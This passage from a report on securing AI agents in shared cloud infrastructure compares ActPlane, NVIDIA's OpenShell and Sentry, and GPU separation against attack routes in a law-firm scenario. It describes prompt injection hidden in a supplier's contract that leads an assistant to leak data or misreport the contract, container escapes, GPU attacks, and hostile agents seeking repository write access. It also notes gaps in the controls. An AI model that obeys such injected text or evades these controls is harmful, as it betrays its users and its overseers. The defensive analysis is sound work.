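A program the agent starts can do things that never appear as a tool call, so some controls have to be in the operating system. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules there with eBPF. For example, the law firm could block any program that has read an uploaded contract from connecting to anything except the gateway.

ActPlane labels programs and files much as Agent-Warden does, but it can also block actions. If a program labelled as having read a contract tries to connect elsewhere, the operating-system kernel blocks the connection and the agent receives an explanation. The agent cannot change rules loaded before it starts, but it can add stricter ones.

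The researchers tested ActPlane with 38 rules from real software projects on 190 recorded tasks, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane got the agent to comply in 86 of those. It wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 harmless tasks, while three existing methods did so in 24 to 28. When ActPlane didn't explain violations to the agent, it noticed almost as many but got the agent to comply in only 27, because the agent didn't know what it had done wrong.

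In a second test, an agent behaved unsafely in 106 of 361 tasks, and ActPlane prevented the unsafe behavior in 78 of them (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. This test gives little evidence about whether ActPlane would stop the supplier's attack, because the model that wrote the rules had access to the instructions containing the unsafe request. The supplier's instruction is inside a contract, so a model that wrote rules from the lawyer's question would have no information telling it to forbid the action.

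ActPlane slowed agents by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. It doesn't inspect the contents of files or messages, and it missed some changes the agent made through a service in another container. It also offers no protection once an attacker controls the operating-system kernel. The firm would still need to protect against container escapes with patches or a small virtual machine around the agent.

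### OpenShell

OpenShell is a more complete product that NVIDIA started and Red Hat helps develop. Red Hat says it controls how agents run, what they can access and which model receives their requests. In November 2026, NVIDIA handed it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the non-profit that also looks after Kubernetes, according to *Nvidia передала независимому фонду систему защиты автономных ИИ-агентов* (2026).

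HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* explains that each agent runs in an isolated environment and can reach the network only through a supervising program. The program blocks any connection the operator hasn't approved, and it can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. *Prompt injection attacks drive Red Hat and Nvidia's OpenShell* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the program also hides credentials from the agent and ties each credential to particular destinations.

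These controls are sensible, but there is little public evidence of how well they work. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes a test by NVIDIA in which hostile agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. Over 12 sessions, an AI reviewer made 416 decisions about what to allow and wrongly approved one request. A fixed check in OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, as it should in this design, and no agent wrote to the repository.

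The test lasted only nine hours and had one target. If the sessions were independent and equally hard, no successes in 12 would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 22% per session. The test also doesn't show whether an agent could send data out through an allowed destination or escape to the host.

NVIDIA also offers Sentry, which monitors agents from a separate processor that the agents can't reach. The company claims Sentry can isolate a misbehaving agent within milliseconds. HotHardware found few details about what that means in practice, and there seems to be no independent test. A monitor on its own processor would at least survive an escape to the host, while eBPF tools might not.

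### Separate GPUs

The law firm's agent already runs without a GPU, but moving its container to another machine would be safer still. An attacker who escaped the container would then not share a host with the inference server, the gateway or the drug company. NVIDIA's reference design also runs agents on ordinary processors and models on GPUs, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026). The extra cost is modest, because machines without GPUs are comparatively cheap.

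Some agents do need a GPU, such as one that starts training jobs for a research team. These agents should use different cards from the ones used to handle users' requests.

Giving each tenant its own GPU costs much more than sharing. Suppose the law firm keeps a GPU busy 30% of the time and the drug company 50%. They could share one that is busy 80% of the time, or pay twice as much for two that are busy 40% of the time on average. If a cloud company had many customers who each used a GPU 30% of the time, it would need less than a third as many GPUs if it could share them perfectly. The actual saving would be smaller because customers' demand overlaps.

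Tenants could instead take turns, each using the whole card for an hour or more. The operator would have to erase the GPU's memory and start from a clean machine each time. Loading a large model after each change used to waste a lot of time, but NVIDIA says that partners using its new tool for restoring saved models cut the wait from 8 minutes to 31 seconds on one type of server. If tenants changed every hour, the time lost would fall from 13% to under 1%. If similar gains hold elsewhere, taking turns could become much cheaper than giving each tenant a separate card.

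Whether giving each customer a separate card is worth paying for depends on the hardware. Unrelated customers shouldn't share an older GDDR6 card with ECC turned off. On HBM cards, separation is only a precaution so far, though customers with very sensitive data have more reason to pay for it. Dividing a card with MIG costs less, but it may not stop GPUBreach.

### Which controls cover which routes

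"Strong" means the control should close the route if it works as designed, and "partial" means it makes the attack harder or reduces the damage. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested all these controls on one system.

| Control | Agent sends the data itself | Code runs next to the model | Code escapes to the host | GPU program attacks GPU memory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
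| Access only to the current client's files | Partial | None | None | None | Someone has to sort the files by client |
| Fixed functions in place of a tool that runs code | None | Strong | Strong | Strong | Less flexible assistant |
| Information-flow control | Strong if it also covers answers | Strong | Strong | Strong | Many unfinished tasks |
| Short-lived or hidden credentials | None | Partial | Partial | None | Changes to each service |
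| Approved connections only, with web addresses filtered from answers | Strong if no approved destination leaks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Keeping the list up to date |
| Operating-system rules such as ActPlane's | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Interference with honest work |
| A separate machine without a GPU for the agent's code | None | Strong | Partial | Strong | One more machine |
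| A separate GPU for each tenant | None | None | None | Partial | Idle GPUs |

Information-flow control covers the most routes, but it makes the assistant fail at half of its tasks, which few firms would accept. Three less disruptive controls cover nearly as many. The law firm should first replace the code-execution tool with fixed functions or, if it needs the tool, move it to a separate machine with no GPU. It should then allow only approved connections and filter the web addresses in answers. Finally, it should let the agent open only the relevant client's files.

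The measures in this list protect the drug company less. Its data is safer once the law firm's agent can't run a stranger's code on the same host, but another tenant could still attack the GPU directly. Only the cloud company can prevent that, by giving each tenant its own GPU and virtual machine.

None of these controls stops the supplier from using his hidden text to make the assistant misreport his own contract. If the assistant tells the lawyer that the firm hasn't overpaid, the supplier keeps the overpayment without stealing any data.
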